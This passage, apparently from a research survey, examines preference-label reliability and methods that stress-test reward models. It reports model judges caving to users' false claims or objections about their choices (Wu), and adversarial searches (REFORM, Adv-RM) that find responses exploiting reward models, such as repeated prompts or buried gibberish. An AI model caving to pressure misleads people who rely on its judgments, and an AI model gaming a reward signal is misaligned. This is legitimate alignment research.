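Lost detail can bias an estimate that compares a rewrite that changes an attribute with a second rewrite that changes it back. Suppose the attribute adds 1 point to the score, but each rewrite drops a detail worth 0.3 points. The second rewrite is then missing two details and the first only one. The estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for responses that started with the attribute and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for those that started without it. The errors cancel only if the dataset contains equal numbers of both.

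Even when the assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. RATE can therefore show that a reward model is sensitive to length or tone, but not that a particular rewrite kept its preference label. It also can't show whether the sensitivity is a fault, since people may care about the attribute too. Someone still has to confirm that the rewrites changed the intended attribute, which Reber and colleagues describe as ultimately a subjective judgment.

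### Pairs labelled as ties

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on edited responses. Their method, Crome, needs both of the judgments that augmentation requires, because some pairs must have a known better response and others must be tied.

For the pairs that differ, a language model first lists attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness. It then improves a rejected response or worsens a preferred one on one of these attributes. The better version in each pair gets the "preferred" label. Srivastava and colleagues call the language model an oracle, and its role is unusually broad because it both defines quality and writes the edits.

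The tied pairs are meant to differ only in attributes that don't matter, such as style. Paraphrasing a response can change its content by accident, so Crome mainly attaches two existing responses to an unrelated prompt instead of rewriting them. For example, "Dolphin and shark." and the longer response that lists three animals are both useless as answers to "How do I reset my router?", so Crome labels them a tie in its training data.

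For a tied pair with a score gap of $\Delta$, the intended loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large gaps, but the accompanying text makes the aim clear.)

Before training, Srivastava and colleagues filter the pairs with a reward model trained only on the original data. If $p$ is that model's probability that one response is better, they keep a pair only when

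$$|p - t| > 0.2$$

where $t$ is 1 or 0 for a pair with a preferred response and 0.5 for a tie. A tied pair therefore stays only if the older model gives one response a probability above 0.7. This concentrates training on pairs that the older model gets wrong or is unsure about, but it can also concentrate wrong labels, just as the violations in a metamorphic test contain a disproportionate share of spoiled texts. Srivastava and colleagues also apply automatic quality checks, but the filter itself can't distinguish a mistake by the older model from a mistake in the label.

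Two responses paired with an unrelated prompt are not always tied. Suppose the prompt asks for help with a router, one response gives instructions for building a weapon, and the other politely refuses to give them. Neither helps with the router, but annotators who put safety first would still prefer the refusal. Labelling the pair a tie would train the model to ignore a difference that matters to them.

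Whether an attribute matters can also depend on the prompt. Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as an example of an irrelevant attribute, yet in their worked example, where the user asks for a table, the language model gives format 15% of the total weight. They argue that a tie under an unrelated prompt teaches the reward model to reward formatting only when the content is relevant. This works if the reward model learns to tell the two situations apart.

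Tie labels can weaken a preference that people really have. Suppose people choose the answer with a table in 70 of 100 pairs that differ only in whether the answer uses one. A reward model fitted to these labels would give the table a 70% chance of winning, or a score gap of 0.85. If 100 similar pairs labelled as ties are added, each tie counts as half a win for each side, so the model's best estimate falls to (70 + 50) / 200 = 60%, and the gap shrinks to 0.41. The model would still rank the table first, but a smaller advantage in another feature could now outweigh it.

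Crome made reward models more consistent. For a model that scores each response separately, accuracy on a reconstruction of reWordBench rose from 61.5% to 69.8%. But that benchmark assumes that its rewrites keep their labels, so a model could also score well by ignoring a change that readers cared about. On unedited, held-out pairs from the dataset used for training, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.0%. That drop is too small to show that the tie labels suppressed something people valued, but a test on unedited pairs would reveal such a loss.

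## How often people disagree about preference labels

A test of whether a rewrite kept its label starts from the original label. But for many preference pairs, a second person who saw the same prompt and responses would have chosen differently. The measured disagreement rate depends heavily on which answers annotators can give and what researchers count as disagreement.

### Rates and causes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets whose prompts come mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The paper treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference.

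A pair is counted as divergent here if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. A stricter count, which requires a significant preference on each side, gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so it understates how much the annotators disagreed.

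Zhang and colleagues then read samples of divergent pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
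| Errors that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher could attribute a disagreement to one of those differences even if one annotator had clicked at random. The researchers who sorted the disagreements also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of about 0.6).

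Some tasks produce far less disagreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. A correlation can be this high when the responses range from very good to very bad, even if the annotators would disagree about which of two responses of similar quality is better.

### Unstable labels and stable rankings

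Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalyzed MultiPref, separating its two groups of annotators. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of the 10,461 pairs of responses, which came from six language models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha counts a tie as a third label, so this includes pairs where only one expert had a preference.

Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, which avoided the need to settle split votes. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners in 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs with such agreement are easier than most. For the whole dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for split votes.

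Yet the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. The rankings can match despite the disagreements because a ranking depends only on how often each model wins, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and crowdworkers reverse 92 of the 1,000 labels, 50 that favoured A and 42 that favoured B. A now wins 592 pairs, so its win rate falls only from 60% to 59.2%.

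The order also held because the models' win rates were fairly far apart. Switching groups changed them by −2.1 to +2.8 points, and most neighbours in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart. One pair was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance of those two swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change position rises to 86%.

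Overall preferences can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the results. But a search for reward-model failures reports individual pairs, so errors in their labels don't cancel out. A model judge's measured accuracy also depends partly on whose labels it has to match. Three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

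### Ties, disagreement and carelessness

Two annotators may give different labels because of a tie, a real difference of opinion or carelessness. Xu and colleagues call a label an "error" only when the reason for it is invalid, such as a misread instruction or a faulty interface. The table shows the pattern each of the three causes should produce in the data if annotators can call a tie.

| Cause | First answers | Answers when the same people judge the pair again |
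|---|---|---|
| Tie | Mostly "tie" | Mostly "tie" |
| Disagreement | Split between the responses | The same split, with the same people on each side |
| Carelessness | Scattered | Scattered differently |

Annotators' first answers often don't reveal whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or a different reading. In a natural language inference example from Xu and colleagues, the premise is that technological advances come in waves, and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. Of 100 annotators, 82 thought the hypothesis followed, 17 thought it neither followed nor conflicted, and one saw a contradiction. The 17 may have doubted that a general statement about technology covers electronics. The one who saw a contradiction may have misclicked, but we can't tell from the votes. Written explanations help, though Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem isn't fully solved by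 them.

Ties are the easiest of the three to record, but many datasets discard them. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback, a popular training set. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois contain the same facts, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, yet the dataset labels one as preferred and the other as rejected.

Guo and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model by requiring a response to win by a margin. If $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, then

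$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. With $\alpha = 0.5$, two responses with equal scores tie 24% of the time. If the scores are 2 points apart, they tie 11% of the time.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, show a similar pattern. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 clear verdicts. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where neither model won more than 60% of the clear verdicts. Disagreement between annotators may not follow this pattern. In MultiPref, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers differed about as often when the two models were close in quality (48%) as when they were far apart (51%).

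Researchers can check for carelessness by asking people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people returned after three days to judge pairs of responses they had already seen. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. In some of the other cases, they may have switched to "about the same", which was also an option.

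The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much steadier. They rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, with some identical pairs included as an attention check. Identical pairs received the maximum score in 46 of 48 ratings. When annotators rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators still disagreed more about meaning than about form, which carelessness is unlikely to explain. A preference study could also include identical responses, which should tie, and repeated pairs, which should get the same answer.

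### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and most did not notice when they were handed the one they had rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in preference labelling.

Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of their choices, they saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response that the worker had rejected. Workers reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four.

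Some workers praised the response they had rejected. One worker chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Of the justifications, 21% drew on the swapped-in response, 34.5% described the response the worker had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either.

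That last group is a reason for caution about the 91%. These workers missed or ignored the change on the page, but they apparently still remembered what they liked. The swap also came after the choice, so ordinary labelling would have recorded the right answer, and the experiment does not show that 91% of labels are unreliable. But it shows that a sensible written reason is poor evidence that a label records what the annotator chose, which matters for separating taste from error by reading annotators' explanations.

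The same workers' ordinary choices are more direct evidence about the labels. These choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would match 50%.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges on 200 pairs. After each model chose a response and gave its reasons, Wu thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models had an easier task than the workers because the conversation still contained both responses and the models' reasons.

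When Wu asked the models to state a choice without giving reasons, four of them became significantly more likely to accept the false report, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a third version, the message reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% among the 13 models with valid data, so a model judge can keep track of its choice and still abandon it when someone objects.

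### Training on swapped labels

Wu then measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and randomly swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

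| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unswapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy barely changes over the first 10%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the changes in ranking. Those changes largely cancel, as they did in Jha's comparison. For accuracy to fall by 0.9 points while 11.3% of rankings change, about 6.1% of pairs must go from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

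The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimated that the gap halved with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's. Like false tie labels, swapped labels shrink the gap before they change which response scores higher. If 80% of people prefer a response, swapping 20% of the labels at random lowers its lead from 1.39 to 0.75. When 50% are swapped, the labels carry no information, and Wu found that the scores followed response length more closely than before.

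Random swaps also have a milder effect than errors concentrated on difficult pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's rankings changed, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, but at worst they would guess and be wrong half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group.

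### The baseline for a preservation test

Suppose a researcher rewrites a response, asks a new annotator to compare it with the other response in the pair, and gets a different label from the original. The rewrite may have changed which response is better, but the two annotators might have disagreed anyway. To estimate how often rewriting changes the label, the researcher needs to know how often annotators disagree on unchanged text.

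Let each annotator independently choose a pair's usual winner with probability $p$. Two labels match if both annotators choose the usual winner or neither does, so the chance of a match is

$$a = p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so nearly a third of the labels would appear to change even though the pairs were identical.

Larger panels agree more often. The majority of five such annotators picks the usual winner 94.2% of the time, so two separate panels of five would choose the same label with probability 0.942² + 0.058², or about 89%. The other 11% of labels would still change by chance.

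A researcher who knows the baseline can correct for it, in the same way as for readers' mistakes about altered film reviews. If rewriting truly reverses a share $s$ of the labels, the measured match rate $m$ is $a(1 - s) + (1 - a)s$, which gives

$$s = \frac{a - m}{2a - 1}$$

With single labels and a measured match rate of 60%, $s$ is 0.08 / 0.36, or 22%. Without the correction, the researcher would have reported that 40% of the labels changed. Single labels also make real changes hard to detect. If rewriting reverses 10% of labels, the match rate falls by less than 4 points with single labels (from 68% to 64%), but by about 8 points when each label is the majority of five (from 89% to 81%).

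The figure of 0.8 is an assumption and may be too high. If the workers in Wu's experiment and the original annotators of HH-RLHF were equally reliable, a match rate of 56.1% implies that $p$ was about 0.67. Majorities of five would then match only about 68% of the time.

The value of $p$ also varies between pairs. If it is 0.95 for half the pairs and 0.65 for the rest, the average is still 0.8, but the majority votes of two groups of five annotators match 82% of the time instead of 89%. Most of the mismatches occur in the half where $p$ is 0.65, and adding annotators reduces them slowly. A researcher should therefore measure the baseline by having new annotators label the same unchanged pairs.

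### Error or difference of opinion

The calculation treats each label as a noisy reading of a single right answer, the usual winner. Many developers make the same assumption when they take a majority vote. Its main attraction is that errors cancel if enough people vote, and Lee gives a rule for how many are enough. If a share $0.5 + \delta$ of people prefer one side, then a standard test at the 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the preference with about

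$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

clear judgments. Lee uses the rule to compare models over many prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for one pair of responses and many people. An 80–20 split takes about 29 people to confirm, and a 55–45 split takes more than 1,000. For close pairs, then, a panel of five is far too small to establish which response most people prefer.

Xu and colleagues argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in what people value, so it should not all be treated as error, and that a majority vote discards the minority view. They compare preference data to a court, which must issue one ruling but also records the dissenting opinions. They want datasets to include every annotator's label so that developers can train reward models on all of them.

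Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict both an average score for each response and how widely people's scores vary. Given two pairs of responses from MultiPref, one with strongly divergent preferences and one without, their model identified the divergent pair 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A standard reward model trained on majority labels identified it 45.8% of the time. Both models predicted which response people preferred about 66% of the time.

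The two views make different predictions about how people will answer when they judge the same pair again. Suppose 80% of labels for a pair favour the first response. If everyone is unsure and picks it with probability 0.8, a person's two answers will match 68% of the time. If instead 80% of people always prefer it and 20% never do, each person's answers will always match, but two different people's answers will match only 68% of the time. The test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that people's own choices vary a good deal. But its participants judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pair, and the study can't show how much consistent people would disagree with each other. Both kinds of variation probably exist in most datasets.

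Whether a rewrite keeps its label depends on whether the label should represent the majority or everyone. Suppose a rewrite lowers support for a response from 80% to 55%. A majority vote still gives the same label, so the rewrite is valid by that standard. But at least a quarter of the people have changed sides, so the label has changed if it should represent all of them. Detecting even this large a shift takes nearly 70 people for each version.

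### Few direct measurements

The studies described so far measure how often people disagree about which of two responses is better. Few studies directly measure whether a rewritten response kept its label, and none of those described so far do.

One of the closest studies is *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), which aimed to stop model judges from favouring their own answers. Mahbub and Feng had a language model replace two words in each answer with synonyms to disguise its author. To check that this did not make the answers worse, they hired 30 people to compare 500 originals with their rewrites. Five people judged each pair without knowing which version was which, and the 2,500 judgments showed no significant preference for either.

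This is good evidence that the edits did little harm on average, but they could still have spoiled some answers. Suppose 5% of the rewrites were so bad that everyone preferred the original, and people split evenly on the rest. The originals would then win 52.5% of the comparisons. If the judgments were independent, a test with 2,500 of them would miss a difference that small about 30% of the time. Improved rewrites could also offset spoiled ones. Mahbub and Feng asked people to compare each rewrite with its original, not with the rival answer, so a small loss of quality could still have reversed a close preference.

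*PairPref* (2026) checks labels after a change to the user's situation rather than to the response, and its labels record whether a known preference of the user still applies. Two annotators reviewed 400 situations and agreed on 99.25%, with a kappa of 0.985. For all 93 pairs marked as unchanged, both annotators supported the original direction. Whether a stated preference applies to a situation is a much narrower question than which of two responses is better, so this level of agreement is unlikely to carry over to rewritten responses in general.

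## How reward-model failure searches decide the class of a rewrite

Programs that search for reward-model failures produce more text than people can check, so most of these programs assume each text's class or use another model to assign it. This is riskier than in an invariance test because the search selects text for its unusual scores, and a response may score low because it really is bad.

### How REFORM writes a response

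*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), presented in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced a search called REFORM. REFORM writes the new text with a language model chosen to keep it clearly in its preference class, and selects among that model's words to find text that the reward model misranks.

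To write a preferred response with a low score, it takes these steps:

1. It selects a prompt from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. These are the pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margins.
2. A language model trained to give preferred responses, called the aligned policy, proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).
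3. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of the five tokens added.
4. The program picks a token, favouring low scores but also taking account of how likely the policy considered each token.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the response is complete.

REFORM tries to write a non-preferred response with a high score by using a misaligned policy, trained on the same data with the labels swapped, and favouring responses that score high.

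REFORM calls its texts variants of the original response, but it writes each one from scratch. The new response may have nothing in common with the original except the prompt, so the usual argument that a small edit preserves the label doesn't apply.

### The sign of the fluency term

Choosing tokens only for their low scores can produce nonsense, so Pathmanathan and Huang add a term for fluency. Their formula for step 4 is

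$$\arg\min_{t} \big[\, r(x, [y_{<i}, t]) + \alpha \log \pi(t) \,\big]$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $t$ is a candidate token, $\pi(t)$ is the probability the policy gives it, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. As printed, the formula favours unlikely tokens. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and two tokens both lead to a score of 1, but one has probability 0.5 and the other 0.05. Their totals are 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 and 1 − 3.00 = −2.00, so the unlikely token has the minimum total.

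The version that Pathmanathan and Huang presented at a 2026 workshop has a minus sign instead. With it, the totals are 1.69 and 4.00, and the program selects the likely token. The plus sign is correct in the formula for high-scoring responses, where the program takes the maximum.

The published code also favours likely tokens, but it doesn't follow either formula exactly. It converts the five negated scores into shares that add up to 1, does the same with the policy's five probabilities, and adds the two shares for each token. It then converts the totals into probabilities and samples a token from them.

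This procedure may make the text less fluent than the formula suggests. Suppose each conversion is an ordinary softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities, at the code's default temperature of 0.6. A token's share from the policy is then at most 0.57, even when the policy gives it a probability of 1, and the other four tokens get 0.11 each. If the reward model also favours that token as strongly as possible, its total is 1.57 and the others' totals are 0.11, so the last conversion gives it a probability of only 74%. The program would then pick one of the other four at least a quarter of the time, which could help explain the many misspellings in REFORM's examples.

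### Who decides the class

REFORM first assumes that any text from the aligned policy belongs to the preferred class. But an aligned policy sometimes writes bad responses, and the search makes them more likely. If a user asks how to build a weapon, for example, the five candidate tokens may include the start of a refusal and the start of an answer. A good reward model scores the answer lower, so a search for low scores tends to choose it. The assumption is therefore most likely to be wrong where the reward model is most accurate.

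Limiting the choice to five tokens reduces this risk. When Pathmanathan and Huang allowed ten or more, the search found more high-scoring non-preferred responses, but the text became less readable.

To evaluate the search, they then asked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to grade the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. A response that declines a forbidden request scores 1, and one that fully carries it out scores 5. They call a new response "appropriate" to the extent that its grade is close to the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't give the exact formula, but a natural one would be

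$$A = 1 - \frac{|h' - h|}{4}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the grades of the original and new responses.

A rewrite's closeness to the original in harmfulness doesn't establish whether it keeps the preference label. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers and manipulate market prices. Both original responses explain how, so neither can have been preferred for being harmless. REFORM's new response is a refusal with erratic capital letters. If a judge graded the preferred original 5 and the refusal 1, the formula above would give an appropriateness of 0, although people who put safety first would choose the refusal over either original. The grades also may not reflect a loss of quality, since a garbled refusal and a clear one can both score 1.

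Pathmanathan and Huang cite Qi and colleagues (2023) as evidence that this kind of grading agrees with human evaluation. Such agreement would support the harmfulness grades, but not the step from a grade to a preference. Pathmanathan and Huang report no human check of REFORM's own texts.

The grades also play no part in choosing the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang describe a filter for retraining that keeps only the new responses that reverse the expected ranking. These enter the training set with their presumed labels, without being relabeled. Like the violations in a metamorphic test, the responses that pass such a filter probably include a disproportionate share of spoiled ones.

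The reported data sizes also leave it unclear whether all the added responses were filtered. Retraining added 4,253 pairs to the 42,537 in Anthropic's HH dataset, and 7,390 to the 73,907 in PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Both additions are 10% of the original dataset, rounded down, which is what REFORM would produce if it wrote two new responses for each of the selected 5% of pairs and discarded none. But the paper acknowledges that the search did not find a failure for every non-preferred response. Either the figures describe the data before filtering, or some unfiltered responses went into training.

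Pathmanathan and Huang say they used the responses without new labels because of the cost, and they suggest another round of human annotation to improve the data.

### The shampoo prank

One of the paper's examples shows why the missing labels matter. The user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Preferred: glitter, dry shampoo, fairy dust or confetti | 3.23 |
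| Rejected: dirt or cat litter, and perhaps crushed vitamin capsules, which might cause an allergic reaction | 0.73 |
| REFORM's new response: a long refusal with non-words such as "rabbbiath" and "repleaos" | −3.56 |

REFORM counts the refusal as a preferred response that the reward model wrongly ranks below the rejected response about cat litter. Someone who puts safety first could agree that even a badly written refusal is better, because the rejected response suggests an ingredient while admitting that it might cause an allergic reaction.

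Both responses shown to the original annotator helped with the prank, and the annotator picked the one with the safer ingredients. That choice is no evidence that the annotator would prefer a refusal to either response. The request is mild, but the refusal treats it as possibly harmful or illegal, offers no alternative and is hard to read. Some people would choose the cat litter response and ignore the part about the capsules.

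The example therefore doesn't clearly meet the paper's requirement that the class be unambiguous. The refusal is probably still harmless, but whether annotators would prefer it to the rejected response depends on what they value. A panel comparing the two directly could settle the question, or show that people disagree.

The score could be wrong even if people are divided over which response is better. The refusal scores 4.29 points below the rejected response, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that only 1.3% of people would choose the refusal. If half of them would, the reward model is far too confident, which is a reason to narrow the gap. But adding the pair to the training data with the refusal labelled as preferred pushes the model to reverse the order.

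### Accuracy after retraining

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the reward model on 512 unaltered pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

The drops are three pairs and about nine pairs, so they could easily be due to chance. These figures come from training a new model on the original and added data together. When the researchers instead continued training the old BeaverTails model on the added pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. Wrong labels might have contributed, but a model trained only on unusual pairs can also forget how to rank ordinary ones.

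The retrained models were more robust to most of the edits tested, with an average improvement of 35% to 45%. A language model edited the preferred responses in the test data by making them wordier or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. The researchers then measured how much less often the models ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. This assumes that the edited response should still be preferred.

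The paper's printed examples give reason to doubt that assumption. The table shows what appear to be the retrained model's scores for three of them.

| Edit | Preferred response | Edited version | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 3.81 | 4.53 | 2.44 |
| Harmful words capitalised | 2.09 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Harmful words repeated | 3.39 | 8.75 | 2.84 |

The original model ranked all three edited versions below the rejected response. The retrained model ranks two of them above it, which counts as an improvement, but it also scores those two above the unedited responses. The wordy version starts by restating the question at length and breaks off mid-sentence, and few readers would prefer it to the original.

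Three examples are too few to show how often this happens. The edits also changed the wording of the prompts, and scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable. But if the robustness test used prompts altered in this way, its comparisons with the rejected responses have the same weakness.

### A second reward model as the oracle

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, which searches only for bad responses with high scores. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to decide which responses are bad.

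Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second one. The researchers put both on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that earn a high value of

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

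The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary language model's responses to the prompt, and $C$ is a penalty for scoring below it. The appendix sets $C$ to −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, but the text makes clear that a penalty is intended. The weight $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12.

With $\lambda$ at 10, a response that scores 1 on $R_1$ and −2 on $R_2$ gets a total of 1 + 20 = 21, while one that scores 2 on both gets 2 − 20 = −18. Once a response passes the threshold, lowering its $R_2$ score by 0.1 raises the total as much as raising its $R_1$ score by 1, so the search mostly favors responses with low scores on $R_2$.

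A filter then keeps a response only if it passes the threshold and its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each response that passes becomes the "rejected" half of a new training pair, and the "preferred" half is an ordinary response to the same prompt with an above-average $R_1$ score. No person or model judge checks the label, and Bukharin and colleagues justify this by the attack's high success rate.

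They tested this use of a second reward model in an artificial setting where a third, "gold" model defined the true quality of every response. $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for responses written by the attacking model, but almost none (−0.05) for ordinary responses. Disagreement between the two reward models is therefore informative when it is extreme, but not very informative for ordinary responses.

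In the same setting, the gold model also rated the attack's response worse than an ordinary one in 99% of cases on the training prompts. But the researchers generated four attacks for each prompt and tested only the one with the largest $R_1 - \lambda R_2$. The labels may be less reliable for responses that only just pass the filter.

The second reward model can also be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses a bad response if both models score it highly. If the second model instead scores a good response too low, the search could put a wrong label in the training data. For example, suppose the second model has the fault that REFORM looks for and gives very low scores to harmless refusals with odd capital letters. If the first model rightly scores such a refusal highly, Adv-RM would treat the disagreement as the first model's error and label the refusal "rejected".

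### Three judges of the same attacks

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models for which no gold model was available, and asked people and two language models to judge the results. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores its response above an ordinary one but the judge considers it worse. They compared Adv-RM with TextFooler, the word-substitution attack, and with over-optimisation, which trains a language model against the reward model for three times as long as is useful.

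| Reward model attacked | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Over-optimisation | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Over-optimisation | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Over-optimisation | 18% | 23% | 19% |
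| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

All three judges found Adv-RM the most successful attack on every reward model. That result is fairly secure, but the success rates themselves depend heavily on the judge. Adv-RM's success rate against Llama-Nemotron 70B is about 25% when Llama 405B is the judge and more than 80% when people are.

The judges agreed most when the damage was obvious. Adv-RM found that a response could get a high score from the Skywork model by just repeating the prompt. For Llama-Nemotron 70B, it put gibberish in the middle of a long text, where a judge could more easily overlook it.

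Bukharin and colleagues warn that model judges may underestimate Adv-RM's success because the attacks can fool them too. That could explain the 24%, but not the TextFooler results, where DeepSeek-R1 classified two to three times as many attacks as successful as people did.

The judging rules may explain part of this. People could rate two responses as similar in quality, and may have done so when TextFooler had only replaced a few words with awkward synonyms. Each model judge compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. A model judge would therefore report more successes than people if it reliably detected small flaws, but fewer if its choice changed with the order. The paper doesn't report how often either judge's choice changed.

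Four human annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which attack had produced each response. The reported standard errors, mostly between 5 and 6 percentage points, are about what one verdict per sample would produce, but the paper doesn't explain how the annotators' answers were combined or report how often they agreed. The model judges used 128 prompts, so the human and model columns don't cover exactly the same responses. Sampling error could explain the gap between 83% and 71%, but not the gaps between 83% and 24% or between 20% and 56%.

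Adv-RM automatically labels the attack's response as worse. For the two Nemotron models, people did not confirm this label in about a fifth of cases. The retraining experiments used smaller reward models, for which the paper reports no human judgments, so the share of wrong labels in those experiments is unknown.

Retraining did help overall. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and a language model trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the artificial setting, adding about 1,000 pairs worked best, and adding more made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar, but wrong labels could have the same effect.

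### Rewrites meant to change the quality

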